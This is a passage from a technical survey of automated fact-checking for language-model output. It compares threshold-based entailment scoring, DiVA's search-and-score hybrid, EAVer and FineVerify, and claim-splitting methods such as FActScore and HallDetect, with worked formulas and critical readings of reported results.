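An entailment score needs a threshold to become a verdict, whereas a judge can answer "true" or "false" directly. Ye and colleagues object that each dataset needs its own threshold. The objection was fair to older scorers such as SummaC-CV, but tuning the threshold barely helped MiniCheck-FT5. Tang and colleagues note that most checkers give scores near the ends of the scale, where moving the threshold changes few verdicts. In Ye and colleagues' own results, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, ahead of their best system at 76.3%.

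The objection has more support on their other benchmark, a collection of summaries, where Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 71.4% at the fixed threshold and their system averaged 78.0%. About three quarters of the difference came from one of the nine subsets, where the verifier scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, and their system scored 94.1%. A fixed threshold can evidently work well on eleven datasets and still fail on the next, though a poor threshold is only one possible cause of such a failure.

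Part of the need for tuning comes from balanced accuracy itself. Suppose a verifier is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where a share *s* of the claims is supported. Passing a supported claim adds to the score in proportion to 1/s, and flagging an unsupported one in proportion to 1/(1 − s). Passing a claim with probability *p* of being supported is therefore the better choice when

p ÷ s > (1 − p) ÷ (1 − s), which simplifies to p > s

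The best threshold equals the share of supported claims, so even a perfectly calibrated verifier needs a threshold of 0.90 for the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 0.23 for the reasoning steps in REVEAL. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is too lenient for the news summaries. Consistent with this, one of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested kept 97.4% of the supported claims in AggreFact-CNN but caught only 36.8% of the unsupported ones. A judge that answers in one word may be just as lenient, but the user has no threshold to adjust.

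In a product, the threshold should depend on how much harm each type of error does. If passing an invented statement does four times as much harm as flagging a sound one, the checker should pass only claims with a probability above 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. This rule requires calibrated probabilities but no tuning for each dataset. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same kind of rule to Jev's probabilities, weighting different errors unequally, the decisions sometimes had a higher weighted error than taking Jev's top answer.

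## A generative model that searches and a trained head that scores

A discriminative verifier can't search for evidence, so in DiVA, published in January 2026, Huang and colleagues paired one with a generative model that can. The generative model searches, and a trained head scores the answer. Built on a 7-billion-parameter model, DiVA ranks short answers much better than the same model does when it searches and then writes out a ranking. More than half of that advantage disappears when both systems work from the raw search results.

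### From a question to a score

DiVA takes a question and one or more candidate answers. One of the paper's examples asks for the famous bridge in the city where the composer of the opera *La costanza trionfante degl'amori e de gl'odii* was born. The candidates are "Ponte di Rialto", "Venice" and a sentence that names the Ponte Vecchio. Vivaldi wrote the opera and was born in Venice, so "Ponte di Rialto" is correct. "Venice" isn't false, but it doesn't name a bridge. The third candidate is wrong because the Ponte Vecchio is in Florence.

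1. Search. The generative model notes what it needs to know, sends one query, reads the results and repeats until it has enough. It can query Google, which returns ten snippets, or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which returns three passages. For the bridge it makes four queries: two about the opera's composer, one about Vivaldi's birthplace and one about famous bridges in Venice.
2. Compression. The same model rereads the search record once for each candidate and reduces it to a list of useful facts and a few lines of reasoning.
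3. Scoring. A second copy of the model, with its word-predicting layer replaced by a regression head, reads the question, one answer and that answer's compressed record. It outputs a single number.

The three answers score 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, which ranks them correctly. Without search, the same kind of model ranked the Ponte Vecchio first, with the explanation that it is "indeed a famous bridge in Venice".

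Besides a summary, the compression prompt calls for step-by-step reasoning and a final verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "intermediate". In another example, the question is which Roman god of the underworld is also called Orcus or Pluto. The compressed record for the answer "Hades" identifies Hades as the Greek god, which makes the answer incorrect. The generative model has therefore judged the answer in words before the head runs, and the head may mostly convert that judgement to a consistent scale. Ranking the answers by the written verdict alone would test this with little extra work, but Huang and colleagues report no such run.

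### Training on pairs instead of grades

It is hard to say how many points out of ten "Venice" deserves in the bridge example. It is easier to say that it is better than "Ponte Vecchio" and worse than "Ponte di Rialto". Huang and colleagues train the head on comparisons of this kind, so they never need an absolute score:

1. Language models write several answers to a question whose correct answer is known.
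2. A large model compares each answer with the correct one and gives it a rough quality label.
3. Huang and colleagues sample pairs in which one answer has a better label than the other.
4. The large model looks at each pair again and confirms the order.
5. DiVA's own search and compression steps produce a record for each answer.

The head then learns by minimising a margin ranking loss:

loss = max(0, *m* − (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer))

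The margin *m* is the minimum lead that the better answer should have, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.1. If the better answer scores 0.62 and the worse one 0.57, the lead is 0.05 and the loss is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so training pushes the scores further apart. If they score 0.75 and 0.20, the lead is 0.55 and the loss is max(0, −0.45) = 0, so training makes no adjustment for this pair. If the head gets the order wrong and scores the better answer 0.40 and the worse one 0.60, the loss rises to 0.30.

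The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 0.2 to every score would leave it unchanged. Nothing in the training therefore makes 0.5 the boundary between true and false, or makes scores comparable between questions. In the paper's two examples, "Ponte di Rialto" scores 0.445 although it is the best answer to its question, while "Pluto" scores 0.458 although annotators ranked it second to "Dis Pater" as the name of the Roman god. To get a yes-or-no verdict from DiVA, a user must first fit a threshold on labelled claims, and a single threshold may not work well across questions.

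The design has a forerunner in Themis, which Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built as a reward model, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Themis decides whether to call a tool such as a calculator or a search engine, reads the result, writes a rationale and then outputs a score through a separate layer. One model learns all of this at once, whereas DiVA trains only the scorer. Its loss for ranking pairs also never quite reaches zero:

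loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of 0.55 still gives a loss of 0.46, so training keeps widening leads that DiVA's loss would not penalize.

Li and colleagues compared Themis with a plain reward model that had the same 7-billion-parameter base and training pairs but no tools. Themis ordered 93.3% of the test pairs correctly, against 75.6% for the plain model. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as translation, dates and weather. On the pairs that called for a Google search, Themis did worse than the plain model (64.9% against 72.4%) when trained on all the tools together, but better (76.1% against 65.1%) when trained only to search. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to messy data, some of it from Reddit. Search results evidently don't always make a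 scoring head more accurate.

### FGVeriBench

Huang and colleagues built the FGVeriBench benchmark because existing benchmarks mostly require a yes-or-no answer. It has 1,679 questions from six public collections. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA supply 940 general-knowledge questions. HotpotQA, Musique and 2Wiki supply 739 multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts, as the bridge question does.

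Each question has three answers written by language models. A proprietary model sorted a pool of answers into correct, intermediate and incorrect, and Huang and colleagues drew one from each group. A model then checked the ranking of the three answers again, and three graduate students reviewed it. Huang and colleagues dropped the question if at least two students rejected the ranking. The students agreed 64.8% of the time, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the task is hard even for people.

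The students approved or rejected an order that a model had proposed, so the labels probably lean towards the model's view. The "intermediate" category also combines different kinds of answers. When the question is the nationality of Alice Delamar's father, the intermediate answer is "I don't have information on Alice Delamar." In the bridge example, it is a true statement that doesn't answer the question. Whether an honest "I don't know" is more factual than a wrong answer is partly a convention, which a model can learn from examples.

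### DiVA against models that write their verdicts

Huang and colleagues compared DiVA with other ways of using the same base model. The table gives Kendall's tau times 100 for two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-4B.

| Set-up | 7B, general | 7B, multi-hop | 4B, general | 4B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, writes a ranking | 60.8 | 38.3 | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| No search, trained head | 60.4 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
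| Search, writes a ranking | 74.1 | 54.3 | 74.8 | 58.6 |
| Search, writes a score from 1 to 10 | 73.9 | 54.6 | 75.1 | 63.7 |
| Search, trained head, no compression | 79.0 | 58.1 | 81.6 | 71.0 |
| DiVA (search, compression, trained head) | 85.6 | 74.6 | 82.9 | 74.5 |

With the 7B model, DiVA orders about 93% of answer pairs correctly on general questions, compared with 87% when the same model searches and writes a ranking. On multi-hop questions, the figures are 87% and 77%. FActScore, an older method that breaks an answer into separate facts and checks each one, reached a tau of 67.4 on general questions and 62.3 on multi-hop ones with GPT-4 as its checker. On multi-hop questions, it beat both 7B models that search and write their verdicts, but not DiVA. The discriminative verifiers MiniCheck and HHEM did worse than FActScore, though their developers built them to compare claims with documents,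 not to rank short answers.

DiVA also did well when Huang and colleagues reduced the labels to correct and incorrect and tested whether each system scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones. The 7B version reached 88.6% on TriviaQA and 71.0% on HotpotQA, against 76.0% and 50.2% for the searching model without a head. Because this test has no middle category, a learned convention about non-answers can't explain the lead. Ties might explain part of it, because a model that can only write "correct" or "incorrect" often gives both answers the same verdict. The 7B model without search scored 43.5% on HotpotQA, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties.

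### What each step contributes

Comparing the table's rows gives a rough estimate of what each step contributes. For the 7B model on general questions, adding search to a written ranking gains 13 points, replacing the written ranking with a trained head gains 5 more, and compressing the search record gains another 7. On multi-hop questions, the same steps gain 16, 4 and 17 points.

Compression therefore contributes more than the head does for this model, so the headline comparison reflects both. The generative models it is compared with receive the raw search record, while DiVA's head receives a summary with reasoning attached. When the head also receives raw records, its lead over the better of the two generative alternatives shrinks from 11.4 points to 4.9 on general questions, and from 20.0 to 3.5 on multi-hop ones. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a model that searches, compresses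 and then writes a ranking.

With the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, compression adds only 1 point on general questions and 4 on multi-hop ones, and the head still leads by 6 to 7 points without it. The raw-record test may also be unfair to the head. Huang and colleagues list a maximum input of 1,024 tokens for training the head, and a few rounds of Google snippets and Wikipedia passages could easily exceed that. If the same limit applied without compression, the head never saw the end of the longer records. That would be consistent with the 7B model's large loss on multi-hop questions, which need more searches.

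A trained head without search is a control. It was trained on the same questions and answers as DiVA's head, so it should also have improved if DiVA had mainly learned to recognise the benchmark's style of bad answer. But it scored about the same as the untrained model on general questions with the 7B base, and almost 6 points worse with the 4B base, so the training helped only when the head was given evidence.

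Having evidence matters more than which source it comes from. Averaged over all six question sets, the 7B version's tau is 51.9 without search, 74.3 with Wikipedia alone, 79.5 with Google alone and 80.1 with both. Three passages from the 2018 Wikipedia therefore provide most of the benefit. The further gain from Google could partly reflect the benchmark's age, since its questions come from public collections and their answers may be on the web in almost the same words.

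Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 count how many of the three answers the search results were relevant to. Accuracy falls when the results are irrelevant, but poor retrieval may not be the only reason, because a question about an obscure topic is hard both to search for and to judge.

### Counting the whole system

Huang and colleagues tried shrinking both DiVA's searcher and its scorer, and found that smaller generative models searched too poorly to give the scorer anything useful. They then kept the searcher at 7 billion parameters and varied only the scorer's size. Ranking quality hardly changed, and even with small scorers DiVA beat a 14-billion-parameter model that searched and wrote its own ranking.

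The size comparison has to include the searcher. The hybrid has 7 billion parameters plus the scorer's, against 14 billion for the competing system, so it is at best about half the size. In the standard version, the searcher and scorer share one base model, and the scorer adds only a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights) and its final layer. This saves storage, but the system still has to run the base model for both searching and scoring.

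Scorer size made little difference to the results, which also suggests that the searcher has mostly answered the question by the time it writes the compressed record. If the scorer were doing the difficult reasoning, a larger one should do better. Huang and colleagues mention the natural next design, a larger model for searching and a smaller one for scoring, but leave it to future work.

Running costs are harder to judge because Huang and colleagues report neither times nor prices. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) puts the usual cost argument for discriminative verifiers in a formula. Choosing among *N* answers with a generative verifier that checks each one *M* times takes

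*N* × (1 + *M*) long generations

If a model generates 16 answers and a generative verifier writes one check for each, they produce 32 pieces of text in total. A purely discriminative verifier needs only the 16 answers and one quick pass over each. DiVA falls between the two. It writes a compressed record for each answer, so it also produces 32 pieces of text, but the records are short. It also has to search.

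### Long texts and choosing the best of sixteen answers

FGVeriBench contains short answers. For longer ones, Huang and colleagues used the biographies that come with FActScore, with three versions for each person. They split every biography into separate facts, as FActScore does, and had DiVA check each fact.

| System | Top answer correct (%) | Kendall's tau × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
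| Qwen2.5-7B, search and written verdict | 46.3 | 25.8 |
| DiVA on Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, search and written verdict | 60.5 | 41.4 |
| DiVA on Qwen3-4B | 65.4 | 47.6 |

Huang and colleagues write that DiVA outperforms FActScore on this test, but only the 4B version does. The 7B version is almost 7 points behind on tau. Even without a scoring head, the newer 4B model beats the 7B version of DiVA, so the choice of base model mattered at least as much as the head here. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 160 people, so the difference between 59.8% and 60.6% would be one or two biographies.

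A second application is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and a verifier picks one. Huang and colleagues had two 8-billion-parameter Llama models write 16 answers per question and measured the word overlap between the chosen answer and the correct one as an F1 score.

| Writer and selector | NQ | Musique | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no selection | 23.8 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
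| FActScore with GPT-4 | 25.8 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| DiVA, 7B | 24.4 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| DiVA, 4B | 26.1 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no selection | 19.2 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| DiVA, 7B | 22.2 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| DiVA, 4B | 22.2 | 11.6 | 19.0 |

DiVA always improves on taking a single answer, by 0.6 to 8.4 points. The smallest gain is on NQ, one of the datasets that supplied its training questions. DiVA beats FActScore in all but one of the comparisons, sometimes by very little. The score of a perfect selector isn't given, so it isn't clear how much improvement was possible. A comparison with choosing the most common of the 16 answers, which needs no extra computation, would also have helped.

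### How fair was the comparison?

DiVA's lead over the written ranking isn't limited to NQ and HotpotQA, the collections that supplied its head's training questions. For the 7B model, the lead averages 14 points on those two collections and 17 on the other four. For the 4B model, it averages 12 points on both groups. The head's training therefore carries over to new collections of short factual questions, though DiVA may still lead because those questions resemble the ones it was trained on.

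A broader version of the worry remains, because a large model labelled the training answers by comparing them with the correct ones, and FGVeriBench's initial labels were made in much the same way. The head was trained on many examples of this kind of judgement, while the methods it was compared with had only a short instruction.

In the main results, the competing generative methods wrote complete rankings or scores from 1 to 10, so yes-or-no verdicts weren't the obstacle. But when asked for a ranking, the model may have simply copied the sample verdict at the end of the prompt, which puts Answer 3 first, then Answer 1, then Answer 2. The paper prints two written rankings in full, both from the model without search, and both have exactly this order. For the question about the Roman god, the model ranked Answer 2 last even though its explanation had named Answer 2 as the best.

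Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but its effect can be estimated. If the answers are in random order, a copied ranking has an average tau of zero, so a model that copied in one case out of ten would lose a tenth of its score. A measured 74.1 would then mean about 82 in the other cases. The searching model's prompt contains the same sample. But the model that wrote scores from 1 to 10 had no sample ranking to copy and did no better on average with the 7B base, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

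Some of the published figures also look like clerical errors. The searching model that writes grades has the same scores with the 7B base as with the 4B base on TriviaQA and on PopQA, to two decimals on both measures, which is unlikely for two different models. One version of MiniCheck has the same pair of scores on PopQA and HotpotQA, although the two datasets have different numbers of questions. These figures don't affect DiVA's results, but they make the averages for the methods it is compared with less certain, particularly for the 4B base.

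The largest gap is the lack of a strong baseline. GPT-4 is used only within FActScore, and the largest generative model that ran its own searches had 14 billion parameters. Far more capable models were available in January 2026, and current ones are better still. DiVA's results show that a 7B or 4B model does better with a trained head than without one, but not that it can match a frontier model with a search engine.

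### Graded scores without a trained head

Huang and colleagues argue that generative models struggle to give finely graded scores. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, found a way around this that requires no training. Their system breaks the question into conditions that a correct answer must meet. A generative model searches for evidence on each condition and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. The score is the share of supported conditions:

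score = supported conditions ÷ all conditions

The bridge question might yield three conditions: the answer names a bridge, the bridge is in the composer's birthplace, and the bridge is famous. "Ponte di Rialto" would score 1, while "Ponte Vecchio", a famous bridge in the wrong city, would score 2/3. The system checks every candidate against the same conditions, so scores are comparable within a question. Unlike DiVA's scores, they also have an absolute meaning, because a score of 1 means the search confirmed every condition. The system stops looking for answers once it finds one that scores 1.

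Zhao and colleagues tested this on difficult search questions, with four attempts at each. GPT-5-mini answered 59.2% correctly with a single attempt and 67.4% when the system picked from the four. Picking by one overall score that the model gave each answer got 64.7%, and picking the most common answer got 60.1%. When at least one of the four attempts was correct, the system picked a correct one 90.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the overall score.

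The advantage over an overall score is therefore modest, at 2.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.7 for Gemini-3-flash. How the system counts missing evidence matters more. Treating "not found" as "supported" reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 50.5%. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a trained scoring head, so their results don't show which approach is better. They show that a model limited to three labels can produce graded scores. DiVA's evaluation didn't include a generative competitor of this kind.

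### EAVer trains one model to search and judge

If training is what matters, it should also work without a separate head. *EAVer*, from September 2026, trains a single generative model to do all the fact-checking of long answers. The model reads a question and an answer, lists the claims in the answer, and labels each claim with a confidence of high, medium or low and its main subject, such as "einstein".

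The model then handles all claims about one subject together. If it is highly confident about all of them, it writes verdicts immediately. Otherwise it searches once for the whole group, writes a one-line memo of what it found, and uses the memo to judge every claim in the group. The memo stays in the model's context for later claims. It serves much the same purpose as DiVA's compressed record, but several claims can share it.

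Claude Opus 4.8 generated the training examples. It was given the correct labels and had to reach them through a search that looked genuine, without mentioning that it had them. Automatic checks rejected examples that broke the format, didn't match the labels or revealed that the labels had been provided. This left 1,447 examples, which the smaller model was trained to imitate.

An optional second stage works only on the verdicts. Its developers took cases in which the model had found enough evidence but still misjudged a claim. They copied the whole record and corrected only the wrong labels, which gave 794 pairs. The model then learned to prefer the corrected version through direct preference optimisation, with the loss

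loss = −log σ(β × (*r* of the correct verdict − *r* of the wrong verdict))

Here *r* is how much the log-probability of the verdict words has risen since the start of this stage, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Like DiVA's loss, this one compares a better item with a worse one, but DiVA compares two answers, each with its own record, while EAVer compares two verdicts on the same evidence. The pairs include almost equal numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims, so the model can't lower the loss just by rejecting more claims.

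The next table shows macro-F1 and the false-verification rate on two benchmarks of long answers, VeriFastScore and FaStFact-Bench. VeriFastScore is also the name of an earlier trained checker. EAVer's training examples came from the same source as the VeriFastScore benchmark, but not from FaStFact-Bench.

| System | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore: F1 | VeriFastScore: false verification | FaStFact-Bench: F1 | FaStFact-Bench: false verification |
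|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0 | 49.54 | 89.18% | 54.30 | 89.72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 61.30 | 74.23% | 70.73 | 61.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.11 | 68.79% | 72.21 | 42.11% |
| FActScore with GPT-4.1 | 35.88 | 64.83 | 56.57% | 64.58 | 47.39% |
| VeriFastScore checker | 15.62 | 70.55 | 38.28% | 64.99 | 36.32% |
| EAVer on Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 | 71.77 | 38.51% | 66.01 | 41.20% |
| EAVer on Qwen3-8B | 3.14 | 73.43 | 41.57% | 74.05 | 35.87% |

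Untrained Qwen3-8B accepts nearly nine out of ten unsupported claims, but with training and search it accepts about four in ten. It also searches far less than the older systems, which look up each claim or sentence separately. Removing the memos lowers macro-F1 on FaStFact-Bench from 74.05 to 72.41 and raises the number of searches per answer from 4.1 to 5.7. The drop in macro-F1 is much smaller than the improvement DiVA's 7B version got from compression on multi-hop questions.

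The comparison has a flaw similar to DiVA's. The untrained Qwen models had no search, so the drop in false verification combines the effects of training and search. GPT-4.1 does 3.5 points better with FActScore's searches than alone on one benchmark but 6 points worse on the other, so search doesn't always help even a strong model. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the evaluation counts only claims whose wording resembles a claim on the official list, and each system extracts different claims. Still, they make it unlikely that search alone produced EAVer's improvement.

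EAVer's second training stage is a cleaner test because it keeps the training evidence fixed and corrects only the verdicts. It lowered the false-verification rate of the Qwen2.5-7B version from 38.51% to 34.16% on VeriFastScore and raised macro-F1 from 71.77 to 72.31. Preference training on verdicts therefore improves a generative checker too, though the gain was smaller than for DiVA's head. EAVer had already learned from more than a thousand examples by then, so it may have had less room to improve. *Veri-R1* (2025) takes a similar approach with reinforcement learning, rewarding a searching model for correct labels, correct evidence and proper format.

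One result in *EAVer* does favour a separate scorer. The model's written confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy on VeriFastScore, where it got 85.1% of high-confidence claims right, 67.3% of medium ones and 80.4% of low ones. The medium claims include familiar facts with an awkward detail, such as the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize, which was the 1921 prize but was presented in 1922. The model states its confidence before it searches, so the labels don't measure its confidence in its final verdicts. But they are still unreliable for ranking claims by how doubtful they are.

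### Training or the scoring head?

DiVA and EAVer together can't settle the question, because DiVA compares a trained head with untrained writing, EAVer compares trained writing with untrained writing, and they use different tasks and measures. An experiment outside fact-checking comes closer to settling it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both kinds of output on the same labels.

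The task is to predict the outcome of a biology experiment from up to 16 related results. A typical hypothesis is that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in one cancer cell line. One version of the model has a scoring head in place of its word-predicting layer. Another writes a probability *p* and receives a reward of 1 − (*p* − outcome)², which is highest on average when *p* is the true probability.

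Training made a larger difference than the type of output. Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had Brier scores no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. The trained versions beat 0.25 in all three fields of biology, whether they used a head or wrote probabilities. The version with the head had the best Brier score (0.177) and the best AUROC (0.820, against 0.752 for Claude Opus 5), but the versions that wrote probabilities had a lower calibration error (0.032, against 0.066 for the head).

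This suggests that a head helps with ranking, which FGVeriBench measures, but may be a disadvantage where the size of the probability matters. The head probably ranks better partly because its scores varied smoothly, while the models that wrote probabilities used fewer than 100 different values, so ties were common. The two versions also differed in their loss and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head. Still, the result agrees with the small gain in AUROC from a decision-model readout that Tang and Zheng describe.

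On this evidence, most of DiVA's advantage over its generative rivals probably comes from the compressed records and the training pairs, and a smaller part from the scoring head. Fine-tuning a rival on the same pairs and records would test this, and it should take little extra work because Huang and colleagues already have both. Users who only need verdicts could get much of the benefit by training a generative checker, while those who need to rank drafts have a better reason to add the head.

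The biology results also suggest that a trained head works less well on new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained the head on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of its advantage on the Brier score. Its probabilities remained on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. DiVA's head transferred well between collections of questions, but the questions in all six are about short encyclopedic facts. A company that wants to check medical or legal answers will probably need to collect new training pairs.

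## Splitting an answer into claims before scoring

A single score is not much help when a summary contains nine accurate statements and one fabricated one. Scoring each claim separately makes each check simpler and shows the user which claim failed. However, the system then has to combine the scores into one verdict, and each extra claim is another chance to make a mistake.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that most later systems follow. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would have hidden a lot. The automatic version has four steps:

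1. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks the biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each.
2. A retriever finds Wikipedia passages for each fact.
3. A language model reads the passages and judges the fact true or false.
4. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.

Human evaluators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI at 71.5%. The measure ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

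The checker in step 3 is generative, but Min and colleagues also tried a stricter version that accepted a fact only if it also passed a second test. This test hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well a retrieval-based model can fill it in. With a 7-billion-parameter language model alone, the estimated scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were off by 14.1 and 17.1 points. Adding the second test reduced these errors to 1.4 and 0.4 points. For PerplexityAI, the error rose from 0.1 to 9.9 points because the two tests together rejected too many facts.

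These are errors in an average, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances, so its averages were often further off. Accuracy on individual facts matters more for a product that flags individual claims.

### HallDetect

HallDetect, from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (August 2026), replaces FActScore's generative checker with an entailment model and checks claims against a supplied document.

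1. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters lists the claims in the answer, up to a maximum of ten. The prompt tells it to copy them exactly, even if they look wrong, so that it doesn't quietly correct an error before the check.
2. The system cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. Some chunks are long enough to hold scattered evidence, and others short enough to isolate one sentence.
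3. An entailment model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is the highest probability of support minus the highest probability of contradiction, and the two can come from different chunks.
4. The system combines the claim scores into one hallucination score:

hallucination score = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is set to 1. The system flags the answer at 0.5 or above.

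The paper's worked example is a news article in which the mayor praises a transit plan and a council member votes against it. The table shows illustrative values for a three-sentence summary.

| Claim in the summary | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million light-rail plan | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
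| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

Two claims have scores below zero, so the system flags the summary. A reviewer can go straight to the sentence that contradicts the claim about the mayor.

The formula is less reliable for invented details that the source never mentions, like the parking. These tend to score near zero, and some will be just above it. Suppose the parking claim scored 0.02 and the other two claims 0.89 each. The hallucination score would be 0.75, and the summary would still fail. But in a summary with nine claims at 0.89 and one at 0.02, the hallucination score is only 0.39, and the summary passes. An invented detail can therefore still go undetected in a long answer, which is the problem splitting was supposed to solve. The ten-claim limit also rules out full checks of texts as dense as FActScore's biographies.

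HallDetect's developers tested it with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B as the splitter, each compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the system flags, and F1 balances the two. The ranges span the results from the three splitters. The last column shows results for the same entailment model applied to the whole answer and the whole source at once.

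| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without splitting or chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
| FalseSum (summaries with planted errors) | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |

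The LLM judges were the same compressed models, prompted to reason step by step and give a verdict. On the news summaries, the Llama judge had an F1 of 0.32 and the Gemma judge 0.59. A method called SelfCheck came much closer to HallDetect, with an F1 of 0.69 to 0.73. It has the model write five summaries of its own and measures how much the tested summary differs from them.

HallDetect's F1 on the news summaries is due in large part to how many of them it flags. With Llama, it caught every hallucinated summary, but 42% of the summaries it flagged had no hallucination. SelfCheck's precision and recall with the same model imply that at most 54% of the summaries contain a hallucination, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of up to 0.70, not far below HallDetect's 0.73.

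The judges were also weak. They were small, compressed models from 2024, so the results don't show how HallDetect would do against a current LLM judge. Its developers name a comparison with MiniCheck as the most important missing experiment, and they don't report running times. The language model reads only the short answer, which saves money, but ten claims can require 310 passes through the entailment model.

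### How claim errors accumulate

A rule that every claim must pass is harsh on long answers. If the verifier wrongly rejects each supported claim with probability *e*, and its errors are independent, then the chance of rejecting a fully supported answer with *n* claims is

P(reject) = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, its errors are independent, and one rejected claim is enough to reject an answer. It will then reject about 40% of fully supported ten-claim answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 35 claims, roughly the number in a biography written by ChatGPT, it will reject 83%. To reject only 5% of supported ten-claim answers, it would have to wrongly reject no more than about one claim in 200.

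A more lenient rule has the opposite problem. Suppose the verifier also catches 80% of unsupported claims, and one of an answer's ten claims is unsupported.

| Rule | Passes a fully supported answer | Rejects an answer with one wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must pass | 60% | 87% |
| One failed claim is allowed | 91% | 31% |

The 87% includes some answers that the verifier rejects for the wrong reason. In about 7% of cases, it misses the false claim but rejects the answer because it flags a true one, which would send a reviewer to the wrong sentence.

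Real errors are rarely independent. If the retrieved document lacks a page, several claims may fail together, and the share of sound answers rejected is then lower than the formula predicts. If all ten claims always pass or fail together, that share is only 5%. HallDetect's high recall and low precision are still what one would expect from a rule that rejects an answer when any claim fails.

Averages avoid the sudden jump. Under FActScore's measure, the same 5% error rate lowers a perfect answer's score only from 100% to about 95%, but the user still has to decide what score is good enough. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight without letting a single one determine the result. It can also be too lenient, since nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10 have a harmonic mean of 0.51, just enough to pass.

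### Claims that lose their context

Splitting can also produce flawed claims. When Hu and colleagues applied FActScore's method to a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, one of the resulting claims was "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A verifier given only this sentence has no way to identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. Other splits lose a "because" or a "but", or repeat the same fact several times.

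HallDetect's developers call lost references their main bottleneck, since a pronoun separated from what it refers to can look like a contradiction. Their prompt probably adds to the problem because it requires standalone sentences but doesn't allow rephrasing, and a sentence that starts with "he" can't stand alone unless "he" is replaced.

A good splitter may not often leave references unresolved. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, and only two of these were unresolved references. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the final scores by 0.006 on average across all 120 texts.

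Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Rewrite the claim. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 used the preceding sentences to fill in missing context, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset. GPT-4's own accuracy stayed the same and MiniCheck-FT5's fell by 0.6 points, while the cost of checking with GPT-4 rose by half. The supplied document probably made most references clear already. Rewriting should matter more when the claim also has to serve as a search query.
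- Add as little as possible. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose claims with just enough context to stand alone, because each added detail is one more thing to verify.
- Remove additions. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends dropping any claim that the original text doesn't support, so that the splitter's inventions don't count against the writer. In one test this removed an average of 1.2 claims out of 43.5.
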